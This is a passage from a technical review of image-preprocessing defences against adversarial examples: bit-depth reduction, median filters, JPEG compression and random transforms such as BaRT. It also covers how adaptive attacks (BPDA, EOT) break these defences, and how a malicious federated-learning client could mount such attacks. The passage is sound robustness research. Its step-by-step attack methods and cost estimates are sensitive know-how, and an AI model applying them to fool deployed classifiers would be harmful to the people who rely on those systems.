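Xu and colleagues tested one pretrained model each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran up to eleven attacks on the first 100 test images that each model classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the CIFAR-10 model, a DenseNet. Iterative FGSM works like PGD, and the few-pixel attack is a version of Carlini-Wagner that changes as few pixels as it can.

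| Filter | Clean | FGSM, 4/255 | Iterative FGSM, 2/255 | DeepFool | Few-pixel attack | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 bits | 94.6 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 bits | 93.1 | 21 | 29 | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 89.3 | 38 | 56 | 83 | 88 | 77 |
| Non-local means | 91.2 | 27 | 46 | 76 | 11 | 53 |

The averages cover a wide range of results. With 4-bit rounding, the model classified 72% of the DeepFool images correctly but only 21% of the FGSM images. This gap is consistent with DeepFool making minimal perturbations while FGSM uses its full budget. The median filter gave the highest accuracy in every attack column, but it also reduced clean accuracy the most, by 5.5 points compared with 1.7 for 4-bit rounding. These tests used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, below the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10.

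Xu and colleagues did not consider the rounding results on colour images good enough for a stand-alone defence, even against attackers who do not adapt to it. Each attack was tested on 100 images, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

They measured clean accuracy on all test images, but attacked accuracy only on images that the unfiltered model had classified correctly. On ImageNet, this makes their MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) look more accurate under attack than without one. With a 2-by-2 median filter, it scored 68.1% on average over the attacks and 65.4% on clean images. Since the unfiltered model was right on 69.7% of images, the attacked figure corresponds to roughly 47% of all images.

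On MNIST, one-bit rounding barely reduced clean accuracy, from 99.43% to 99.33%, and raised accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.3 (on the 0-to-1 scale) from 54% to 92%. Accuracy against the few-pixel attack stayed at zero. Xu and colleagues also compared rounding with PGD-based adversarial training, this time on all 10,000 test images. Adversarial training did better at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, which is larger than the budget used in training, accuracy fell to 14.84% with adversarial training alone, but was 87.60% with rounding alone and 94.21% with both. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for combining the two methods, but the digits are nearly black and white and the attacker ignored the rounding. The gains would probably be much smaller on colour photographs.

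### The price of compressing harder

Das and colleagues tested JPEG on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-v2 50, a standard convolutional network. They varied only the quality setting, so their results directly show the trade between clean and robust accuracy. Both attacks in the table had a budget of 4/255. The last column is the gain in accuracy against iterative FGSM divided by the loss of clean accuracy, each measured from the row above.

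| JPEG quality | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 75.59 | 18.40 | 7.49 | |
| 100 | 74.95 | 44.00 | 52.52 | 70 |
| 80 | 74.23 | 46.66 | 57.86 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 72.97 | 49.33 | 60.74 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 71.48 | 51.81 | 62.14 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 67.72 | 55.81 | 62.43 | 0.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the mildest setting. JPEG compression at quality 100 is almost invisible, yet it raised accuracy against iterative FGSM from 7% to 53%. The rounding steps at that quality are tiny, so the reduced colour resolution may account for part of the effect. More likely, even this slight change disrupts the iterative attack's close fit to the exact pixels. If so, the gain is due more to the attack's sensitivity to small changes than to JPEG itself.

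After that, the gains shrink quickly. Lowering quality from 40 to 20 reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points and raised accuracy against the iterative attack by 0.3 points. Accuracy against one-step FGSM rose with each reduction in quality, but by the last step, each point gained came with a loss of about one point of clean accuracy.

The best setting depends on how many inputs an attacker touches. If a fraction $p$ of inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

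$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{robust}}$$

In the iterative FGSM results, quality 80 beats no compression once $p$ exceeds 2.6%. Quality 40 beats quality 80 only if $p$ exceeds 39%, and few deployed models would face that many attacks. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong if attackers choose which errors to cause. Even so, it favours mild over strong compression, at least against an attacker who ignores the defence.

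The abstract of the same paper reports that the methods eliminate up to 98% of attacks by an attacker who has the model's weights. That figure matches the share of lost accuracy that JPEG compression at quality 100 or 90 recovered against DeepFool. Accuracy rose from 9.78% to 74.41%, compared with 75.59% for the undefended model on clean images. DeepFool's perturbations in this test were on average less than a twentieth the size of FGSM's. JPEG at quality 80 recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to FGSM.

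Zhang and Gao measured a larger loss from JPEG compression than Das and colleagues did, also with a ResNet-v2 50 on ImageNet. Their model's clean accuracy was only 65.4%, and JPEG at quality 75 lowered it by 4.9 points to 60.5%. Das and colleagues lost 1.4 points at quality 80 and 2.0 at quality 70. Different pretrained weights or image sizes could explain the gap. As a share of each model's clean accuracy, the two studies' results are similar for iterative FGSM at 4/255 (76% and 77%) but differ for one-step FGSM (45% and 62%). A single figure for the accuracy lost to JPEG would therefore be misleading, and anyone who adds JPEG to a federated model should measure the loss on that model.

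JPEG compression improved accuracy against FGSM less as the perturbation budget grew. Zhang and Gao found that at 2/255 it raised accuracy from 17.5% without a defence to 41.1%. The gain was smaller at 4/255, from 14.4% to 29.4%, and at 8/255, from 13.2% to 21.1%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which even severe compression, at JPEG quality 10, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks at 16/255.

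Some of the accuracy that JPEG loses on clean images comes from the way it treats colour. Zhang and Gao kept the standard quantisation table but skipped the conversion to brightness and colour channels, and accuracy improved on both clean and attacked images. They then built a table with small rounding steps for the frequencies where clean images dominate and larger steps for those where the perturbation does. This table improved accuracy further against every attack except FGSM when they applied it directly to red, green and blue, but accuracy fell drastically when they combined it with the colour conversion. In their comparison, Feature Distillation, the JPEG variant with a quantisation table made for networks, was slightly less accurate than plain JPEG on clean images (59.5% against 60.5%) but more accurate under iterative FGSM at 4/255 (53.3% against 50.0%).

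An attacker without the weights does less damage, which leaves less accuracy for a defence to recover. Zhang and Gao crafted images on a ResNet-v2 101 and tested them on a ResNet-v2 50. Without any defence, the ResNet-v2 50 kept 34.6% accuracy against FGSM at 4/255. JPEG added 5.5 points there, but only 1.5 points against iterative FGSM. Against TI-FGSM, a transfer attack that smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly, JPEG lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 52.9% at 2/255. This fits the frequency account of JPEG, since compression removes less of a smoother perturbation. In these tests, JPEG helped much more against an attacker who had the weights and ignored the defence than against one who had to transfer the images from another model.

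### The three transformations side by side

None of these studies reported accuracy for bit-depth reduction, smoothing and JPEG on the same model. Xu and colleagues tested bit-depth reduction and smoothing, and Das and colleagues tested smoothing and JPEG. Both tested a 3-by-3 median filter, which allows a comparison. The next table puts their ImageNet results on one scale, with each model's clean accuracy before any defence set to 100. The conversion is approximate because it ignores images that a model classifies correctly only after filtering.

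| Model and filter | Clean | DeepFool | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MobileNet** (FGSM 2/255, iterative 1/255) | | | | |
| No filter | 100 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 100 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 98 | 44 | 5 | 4 |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 94 | 72 | 22 | 28 |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 89 | 66 | 33 | 41 |
| **ResNet-v2 50** (both 4/255) | | | | |
| No filter | 100 | 13 | 24 | 10 |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 94 | 93 | 68 | 79 |
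| Median, 5 by 5 | 77 | 77 | 66 | 71 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 98 | 98 | 62 | 77 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 81 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 90 | 89 | 74 | 83 |

The same 3-by-3 median filter scored 33 against FGSM on one model and 68 on the other, although the second model faced twice the perturbation budget. The network and the details of the attack evidently matter at least as much as the filter. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident mistakes, which are harder to undo, and MobileNet may be more fragile. The scores of 5 for 4-bit rounding and 67 for JPEG are therefore not directly comparable.

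The filters are easier to rank within each model. On the MobileNet, rounding reduced clean accuracy the least but gave almost no protection against attacks that used their full perturbation budget. On the ResNet, JPEG and the median filter performed similarly. JPEG at quality 40 had nearly the same clean accuracy as the 3-by-3 median filter (71.5% against 71.1%) and was 2 percentage points more accurate against iterative FGSM. The 5-by-5 median filter was worse than the 3-by-3 one in every column.

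The table omits rounding to 3 bits, which is common in later comparisons, because Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on photographs only down to 4 bits. Guo and colleagues tested 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression at quality 75 on a ResNet-50 but reported the results only as curves, so exact figures are missing for both. They call both "weak defenses" in their hardest test.

JPEG compression is also fast. Das and colleagues compressed 50,000 images on a desktop computer in at most 107 seconds, or about 2 milliseconds per image. The median filter took 14 times as long.

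### Training on transformed images

Guo and colleagues ran three experiments on ImageNet to measure how much training on transformed images helps, using a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of about 76%. They expressed the attack budget as the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, and used 0.06 for their main comparisons, which is about 6/255 per pixel for iterative FGSM.

The first experiment left the network unchanged and transformed only the images at inference. The attacks fooled the undefended network almost every time. With image quilting or the pixel-dropping reconstruction (total variation minimisation), the network classified 30–40% of attacked images correctly, and with predictions averaged over 30 random crops it classified 40–60% correctly. The comparison slightly favours cropping, because the network had seen random crops in training but none of the other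 transformations.

The second experiment retrained the network on transformed images and tested it on the same attacked images as before. Every transformation worked much better, and quilting now withstood 80–90% of the attacks. However, retraining had changed two things at once. The network had learned to classify transformed images, and the attacker no longer had its weights, because the attacked images had been made using the old network.

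In the third experiment the attacker got the retrained weights but still ignored the transformation. Guo and colleagues give exact figures for quilting in both situations, at a budget of 0.06:

| Attack built on | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| The retrained network | 69.7 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 30.5 |

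About half of the robust accuracy disappeared once the attacker had the right weights. The remaining 30–40% is roughly what quilting achieved without retraining in the first experiment. For quilting, then, retraining seems to have mainly repaired clean accuracy, which the transformation had severely damaged in the ordinary network. This is useful, but it is a different benefit from the one the second experiment appears to show.

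A malicious client in a federated system is in the position of the third experiment, since it holds the retrained weights.

Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with a model trained on adversarial examples that others had built with FGSM. That model kept 69% accuracy against FGSM and 2% against DeepFool, while the cropping defence kept 50% and 45%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained model but did not know about the transformations.

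Das and colleagues "vaccinated" models by retraining them on compressed images. This added more than 7 points against the stronger attacks, but the attacker had only the original weights. Each vaccinated model did best on images at the quality it had trained on. Similarly, Zhang and Gao's model tuned on quality 50 did badly on uncompressed images, even though they had first tuned it on higher qualities. They concluded that one network can hardly do well at both low and high quality, and used an ensemble of five. A federated system in which each client picks its own compression setting would have the same problem, because its single global model would have to handle images of different qualities.

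### What randomness adds, and what stacking costs

Das and colleagues report that SHIELD, which picks a random JPEG quality for each block, beat every fixed quality setting. Its accuracy was 65.6% against iterative FGSM and 59.3% against FGSM, compared with 62.5% and 55.8% for the best fixed settings. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.1%. But SHIELD also used four retrained models, and two other comparisons in the paper suggest that the gain came from those models.

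The first test used eight retrained models, each voting on images at its own fixed quality, with no randomness. They scored 73.5% on clean images and 59.9% against FGSM at 4/255, both slightly better than SHIELD, but used twice the computation. The second test applied the random blocks without any retraining to two other networks, Inception-v4 and ResNet-v2 101, on clean images and on images from four transferred attacks. In nine of the ten cases, the best fixed quality beat the random mixture by between 0.7 and 3.2 points. The researchers picked the best quality for each attack afterwards, which favoured the fixed setting. So against an attacker who ignores the defence, random blocks added no accuracy. These tests don't show whether the blocks' unpredictability helps against an attacker who tries to anticipate them.

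NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post about the work of Raff and colleagues, gives results for BaRT with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attack replaced missing gradients with estimates and averaged over as many as 40 random draws per step. In preliminary tests, attacks of this kind always defeated each transformation used alone.

The undefended network scored 76% on clean images and 0% under attack. With five random transformations per image it scored 65% and 16%, and with ten it scored 65% and 36%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 93% to 85% on clean images and was 57% under attack with ten transformations. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer never succeeded against ten transformations.

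The transformations lower accuracy on clean images by 11 points, several times the drop from mild JPEG compression on a comparable network. The post gives the same clean accuracy for five and ten transformations, although a longer chain should distort images more. It may have used one measurement for both, in which case these figures don't show how much the last five transformations reduce accuracy. The table also gives no perturbation budget. The advertised "24x" improvement compares 36% with the 1.5% of an adversarially trained Inception v3, so much of it comes from the near-zero baseline.

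Mahmood and colleagues point out that the original evaluation covered only ImageNet and only attackers with access to the weights, so it did not test smaller images or transfer attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* later found that the attack itself was too weak because its gradient estimates were poor for some of the transformations, so the robust accuracy of 36% is probably too high as well. If 36% is correct, BaRT with ten transformations would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 23% of all inputs. A lower robust accuracy would raise that threshold.

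## Attacks designed with the transformation in mind

Most robust accuracy figures for rounding, smoothing and JPEG come from attackers who ignored the transformation. Taking it into account is harder because rounding removes the gradient that PGD follows, and a random transformation changes the gradient with every draw. By 2018, researchers had general solutions to both problems. Several published defences dropped to zero accuracy when re-tested with these methods, and a stronger attack of the same kind later removed much of BaRT's measured robustness.

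### Why rounding stops a standard attack

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With a transformation $T$ in front of the model $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)),y\big) = J_T(x)^\top\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

where $J_T$ holds the rate at which each output pixel of $T$ changes with each input pixel. Bit-depth reduction is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges between them, so $J_T$ is zero for almost every image, whatever the network's own gradient looks like. PGD follows only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. The attack therefore returns the image it started from, and the measured robust accuracy is simply the clean accuracy.

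The same model may be easy to fool, because the gradient describes only infinitely small changes and an attacker can make larger ones. For example, under 3-bit rounding, the slope at a pixel value of 88 is zero, but raising the value to 92 takes it across a rounding boundary.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this problem obfuscated gradients. The defence's design denies the attacker a useful gradient, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget. They describe three causes:

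- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because of a step like rounding or because of numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary from draw to draw because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, which makes the whole computation behave like an extremely deep network.

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG shatter gradients, and choosing settings at random makes gradients stochastic. Smoothing on its own does neither. A Gaussian filter computes a weighted average and a median filter outputs one pixel from its window, so PGD can use the gradients through both without special methods.

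Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had chosen.

### Approximating the missing gradient

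Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defended model exactly as it is, rounding included, and approximates the transformation only when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation is to pretend that the transformation does nothing. Since a preprocessing step has to keep the image recognisable, $T(x)$ is close to $x$, and the attacker can treat its slope as one:

$$\nabla_x f(T(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=T(\hat x)}$$

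The attacker transforms the image, takes the network's gradient at the transformed version, and applies the step to the original.

Suppose a pixel starts at 88, the gradient points towards a brighter value, and PGD with BPDA takes steps of 2. The first step moves the pixel to 90, which still rounds to 72.9, so the model's input does not change. The second step moves it to 92, which rounds to 109.3. Ordinary PGD would have left the pixel at 88. Some of BPDA's changes never affect the model's input, because a pixel that starts at 100 and rises to its limit of 108 rounds to 109.3 throughout.

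If the identity function is too crude an approximation, the attacker can use any differentiable function that resembles the transformation, such as a small neural network trained to imitate it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the approximation should be used only to compute gradients. Using it in the forward pass as well made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA usually needs more iterations than ordinary PGD because the approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate.

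The condition $T(x) \approx x$ creates a problem for the defence's designer, because a transformation that barely changes the image is easy for an attacker to approximate, while changing the image a lot reduces clean accuracy.

### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker does not know which value $r$ the victim's device will draw, so the attack optimises the model's average output over the distribution of draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

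$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[f(T_r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla_x f(T_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(T_{r_j}(x))$$

At every step, the attacker draws $n$ new values of $r$, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image along their average. If the transformation also rounds, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each gradient.

A large number of possible patterns is weak protection because the error of the estimate depends on $n$ and on how much the gradients differ between draws, and hardly at all on how many patterns there are to draw from. Ten draws per step were enough for Athalye, Carlini and Wagner to break a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The attacker does need new draws each time. Xie and colleagues had tested their random resizing and padding against an attack that used a small, fixed set of patterns, and the re-test showed that this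 attack had fitted its perturbation to those particular patterns.

### Re-tests of transformation defences

The re-test of Guo and colleagues' defences used EOT against random cropping, BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods against quilting and the pixel-dropping reconstruction. The attacker had to make an Inception-v3 model assign each of 1,000 ImageNet images to a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. In the original tests, the strongest of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalised $\ell_2$ budget of 0.01. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 0% and the model assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class.

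That budget is a sixth of the 0.06 that Guo and colleagues used for their main comparisons. The re-test gives the root-mean-square change per pixel as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. Only 0.005 is possible, because pixel values never exceed 1 and the change is a hundredth of the image's magnitude. A change of 0.005 is little more than one level on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Guo and colleagues credited much of their success to the attacker not knowing the random draws. The attacker in the re-test did not know them either, only their distribution. As quilting's designers pointed out to the re-testers, it may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the device builds the quilt.

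Random resizing and padding did no better. Under its designers' strongest attack, the model had kept 32.8% accuracy on the images it originally classified correctly. EOT reduced this to 0.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The re-test counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model on all ten random draws, so keeping the draw secret gave no protection.

Thermometer encoding, a close relative of bit-depth reduction, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that record which of several thresholds the value exceeds. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, a model using the encoding without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had generated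 their training examples with a weak attack, and the model had learned to resist only that attack.

Adding a random transformation to federated adversarial training could make the model less robust than adversarial training alone if clients build their training examples with an attack that handles the transformation badly. Handling it properly takes more computation, because using ten random draws of the transformation per attack step multiplies the number of gradient computations by ten.

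### BaRT under a stronger attack

Raff and colleagues attacked their own defence, BaRT, with both BPDA and EOT and still reported 36% accuracy, so they described it as resilient even after accounting for obfuscated gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, by Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, tested that claim. Raff and colleagues helped with details but could not release their code or weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 40 PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent for nearly the full set of transformations and for the differentiable ones alone.

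| Gradient used for the transformations | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Small networks that imitate them (the designers' method) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where it exists, imitation elsewhere | 25.2 | |
| Exact | | 26.1 |

The designers' imitation networks gave the attack less useful gradients than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The networks were also trained on untouched images but received partly transformed ones during the attack, and a single bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations.

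The researchers who did the re-test then tried to build the best random defence they could. They used 33 transformations, replacing the non-differentiable ones with smooth substitutes, and tuned the settings with an automated search for robustness. They also strengthened the attack in three ways.

- **Objective.** Ordinary EOT averages the loss over the draws, while the defence averages its predictions. The new attack averages the model's raw class scores first, then widens the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one.
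- **Gradient.** The attack gives less weight to the part of the gradient that passes through a ResNet's main layers and more to the part that passes through its shortcuts. Earlier work had found that this makes attacks transfer better between models.
- **Momentum.** Each step includes a running average of previous steps, so that the noise in individual gradients partly cancels.

The changes all address noise in the gradient, and the strongest attacks had gradients that varied least between draws. For smooth, convex problems, the error of this kind of optimisation after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. Once the second term dominates, halving the noise reduces the error as much as taking four times as many steps. Neural networks are not convex, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that randomness can slow an attack without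 removing the adversarial examples.

| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Strengthened EOT | 6.3 | 29.9 |

On Imagenette, an attack designed with the transformation in mind cut a defence's accuracy to about 6%, although the defence had appeared to be about 70% accurate. Momentum contributed most to the attack. Momentum alone cut accuracy to 23%, while the new objective and gradient without momentum cut it only to 51%. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks for models without randomness, barely reduced accuracy, partly because it stops working on an image after the model's first mistake, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next random draw.

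The defence did better on CIFAR-10, keeping 30% accuracy where an undefended model had none. But two adversarially trained models kept 45% and 47% at the same budget, with nearly the same clean accuracy as the random defence. On Imagenette, the same two methods kept 37% and 33%.

Combining the random defence with adversarial training brought accuracy under attack to 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 9% on Imagenette. Training used 50 attack steps, while the strengthened attack needs more than a thousand before accuracy levels off. Sitawarin and colleagues considered thousand-step training too computationally demanding to try on Imagenette, and a phone training on battery power would be much less able to do it.

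### Attackers without the weights

A defence can fail against white-box attacks and still be useful against outsiders. Mahmood and colleagues tested this for nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their attackers trained a substitute model and transferred adversarial examples from it. The weaker attacker used the original training images and labels. The adaptive attacker queried the defended model and trained the substitute on its outputs, so the substitute also copied the defence's behaviour. The researchers measured how many percentage points of accuracy each defence added to the undefended network.

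Seven of the nine defences added less than 25 points of robustness on each dataset. BaRT was one of the two exceptions on Fashion-MNIST, where using six transformations lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Using eight lowered it by about 21 points without improving robustness further. On CIFAR-10, BaRT added at least 12 points against an adaptive attacker with all of the training data. Against attackers with 75% of the data or less, BaRT with one, four or seven transformations did about as well as no defence, and with ten it usually did worse. Ten transformations lowered clean accuracy on the 32-by-32 images to about 48%, which leaves very little room for robustness.

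Milder transformations performed poorly. Feature Distillation, the JPEG variant, added 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the data, and otherwise matched the undefended network or did worse. Random resizing and padding followed by a distribution classifier gave no significant gain on either dataset. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the defence's convolutional layers, which are the same as in the undefended model, so examples that fool one model tend to fool the other.

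Mahmood and colleagues left out attackers who only send queries and never train a substitute, because earlier work suggested that even a little random noise may stop them. Random transformations probably help most against these attackers.

### Could real attackers do this?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have this much knowledge or computing power. NVIDIA's post on BaRT compares the defence to cryptography, where the aim is to make an attack require too much computation to attempt. Transforming an image took a few hundred milliseconds, while running all the attacks in the evaluation took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX deep learning servers. Similarly, *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) notes that claims about security consequences are sometimes exaggerated, and that critics want clear security requirements before anyone evaluates a defence.

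Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. In their view, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. BaRT's case also differs from cryptography, because a better optimiser doesn't greatly reduce the computation needed to break a good cipher. Still, the reply is reasonable for an outsider who can only use an app and has no copy of the model. That person has to extract information through queries, and the defence makes a new random draw for each one.

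It works much less well for a malicious client in a federated system. None of these re-tests attacked a federated model, so the comparison is an inference, but the client is in much the same position as the re-testers, with access to everything except the victim's random draw. The client can also test candidate images privately for as long as it likes, without querying the server.

Computing power is a small obstacle for this attacker. A strengthened attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step needs 10,000 gradient computations for one image. A client that holds 500 images and makes five passes over them computes 2,500 gradients in one round of training, so the attack takes about as much computation as four rounds, plus the time for the transformations. A client with a slow phone can copy the weights to a rented server. The year of DGX time was for a whole evaluation, which an attacker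 who wants one working image doesn't need to repeat.

Where clients have personalised models, the attacker has only a related model and a share of the data. This attacker knows less than the one in the white-box re-tests but more than the one in the substitute attacks of Mahmood and colleagues. Random transformations might add a little protection in this setting, although BaRT's results on CIFAR-10 are not encouraging.

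### A checklist for robustness claims

These checks apply to any reported robust accuracy for a transformation, whether the model is federated or not.

1. **What did the attacker know?** Look for the norm, the budget, and whether the attacker had the weights, the transformation and the distribution of its random settings. For a federated model whose clients are not all trustworthy, the answer should be all three.
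2. **Did the attack go through the transformation?** It should use exact gradients where they exist and an approximation elsewhere. A learned approximation needs a comparison with the identity, which beat it in the BaRT re-test.
3. **Did a random defence face enough draws and steps?** The attacker should take new draws at each step and continue until accuracy stops falling. Fifty steps were far too few for the tuned defence on Imagenette, and a good score against AutoAttack alone says little about a random model.
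4. **Are there signs of obfuscated gradients?** Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five:
   - One-step attacks beat iterative ones. This happened in the JPEG tests by Das and colleagues, where one-step FGSM did more damage than iterative FGSM once the images were compressed.
   - Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. Transferred examples cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, when its designers' white-box attack had left 80%.
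   - An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
   - Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
   - A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
5. **How does the test combine several attacks?** An image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, each leaves 50% accuracy on its own, but the model's robust accuracy is zero.
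6. **How does the test count random outcomes?** Take an image that the model gets right on 40% of independent draws. If the attack must succeed on ten draws out of ten, the image looks robust 99.4% of the time. If one success in ten is enough, it looks robust about 0.01% of the time. A client that sends the same image to many others needs only some of them to misclassify it, so the second count is closer to that threat.
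7. **What is the comparison?** The claim should give clean accuracy with and without the transformation, and the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model on the same data at the same budget.
8. **Can anyone else run the test?** Without public code and weights, a re-test has to rely on a reconstruction, and a gap between the two sets of results may partly reflect differences in the models.

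## What theory proves about random preprocessing

The re-tests broke random transformations one at a time, and designers could always respond with more randomness. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue that these defences share a weakness. Random preprocessing protects a model only while the model's answers vary from one random draw to the next, and training the model to cope with the transformation removes that variation. Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise and takes a majority vote of the model's answers, is an exception and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

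### Why tolerance removes the protection

A model is invariant to a random transformation $T_r$ if

$$f(T_r(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every draw } r$$

If $f$ is fully invariant to the transformation, any image that fools $f$ also fools the defended model on every draw, so the attacker can ignore the transformation. Real models are only partly invariant, and Gao and colleagues used a toy problem to work out what happens in that case.

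Each input $x$ in the toy problem is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for class +1 or −1 for class −1. The best classifier outputs the sign of $x$. The attacker may shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defence adds a random number $r$ with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so it shifts the inputs as well as adding noise. The table gives the results in per cent for $\sigma = 1$.

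| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, among inputs first classified correctly ($\epsilon=1$) | Robust, among all inputs ($\epsilon=1$) | Robust, among all inputs ($\epsilon=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence: sign of $x$ | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| Random defence: sign of $x+r$ | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 60.9 |
| Retrained: sign of $x+r-1$ | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 69.1 |

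Gao and colleagues measure robust accuracy as in the third column. (The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives 67.7 for the random defence in one passage, but the formula gives 70.4.) On this measure, the defence raises robust accuracy by 11 points. Retraining moves the decision threshold to suit the shifted inputs, which recovers some clean accuracy but loses some of the gain in robust accuracy. A majority vote over many draws averages out the randomness and restores the undefended classifier.

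Their theorem extends this to every threshold $k$ between 0 and 1. The rate of invariance $R(k)$ is the probability that the classifier "sign of $x+r-k$" agrees with the undefended classifier. As $k$ moves from 0 (untrained) to 1 (the best threshold for transformed data), $R(k)$ and clean accuracy strictly increase, while robust accuracy strictly decreases. Majority voting then raises $R$ to 1 and lowers robust accuracy further.

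The proof takes $\epsilon = \sigma = 1$, and there the formula simplifies to

$$\text{robust accuracy}(k) = \frac{0.5}{\text{clean accuracy}(k)}$$

So the trade-off arises only because the third column excludes inputs that were misclassified before the attack. The defended classifier misclassifies more of these inputs, which raises its score, but it withstands the attack on exactly half of all inputs at every threshold, as the undefended one does. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that the apparent robustness results from the errors the defence introduces.

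Over all inputs, the defence lowers robust accuracy from 69% to 61% at the smaller budget of 0.5. It helps only when the attacker is very strong. At a budget of 2, the same formulas give a robust accuracy of 16% without the defence and 29% with it, because the attack usually succeeds without the noise, and the noise sometimes undoes it by chance.

These results apply only to a linear classifier with one input, so they prove nothing directly about image models. Experiments would have to test whether the same thing happens in a neural network.

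### Fine-tuning against a random defence

Gao and colleagues placed up to six of BaRT's transformations in front of a ResNet-34 with 96.9% accuracy on Imagenette. The transformations were noise, Gaussian blur, median blur, swirl, colour rounding to between 8 and 200 levels, and random deletion of frequency components. These cover rounding and smoothing but not JPEG. The attack ran for 200 steps through the transformations, with a budget of 8/255. The model's prediction was the majority vote over 500 draws.

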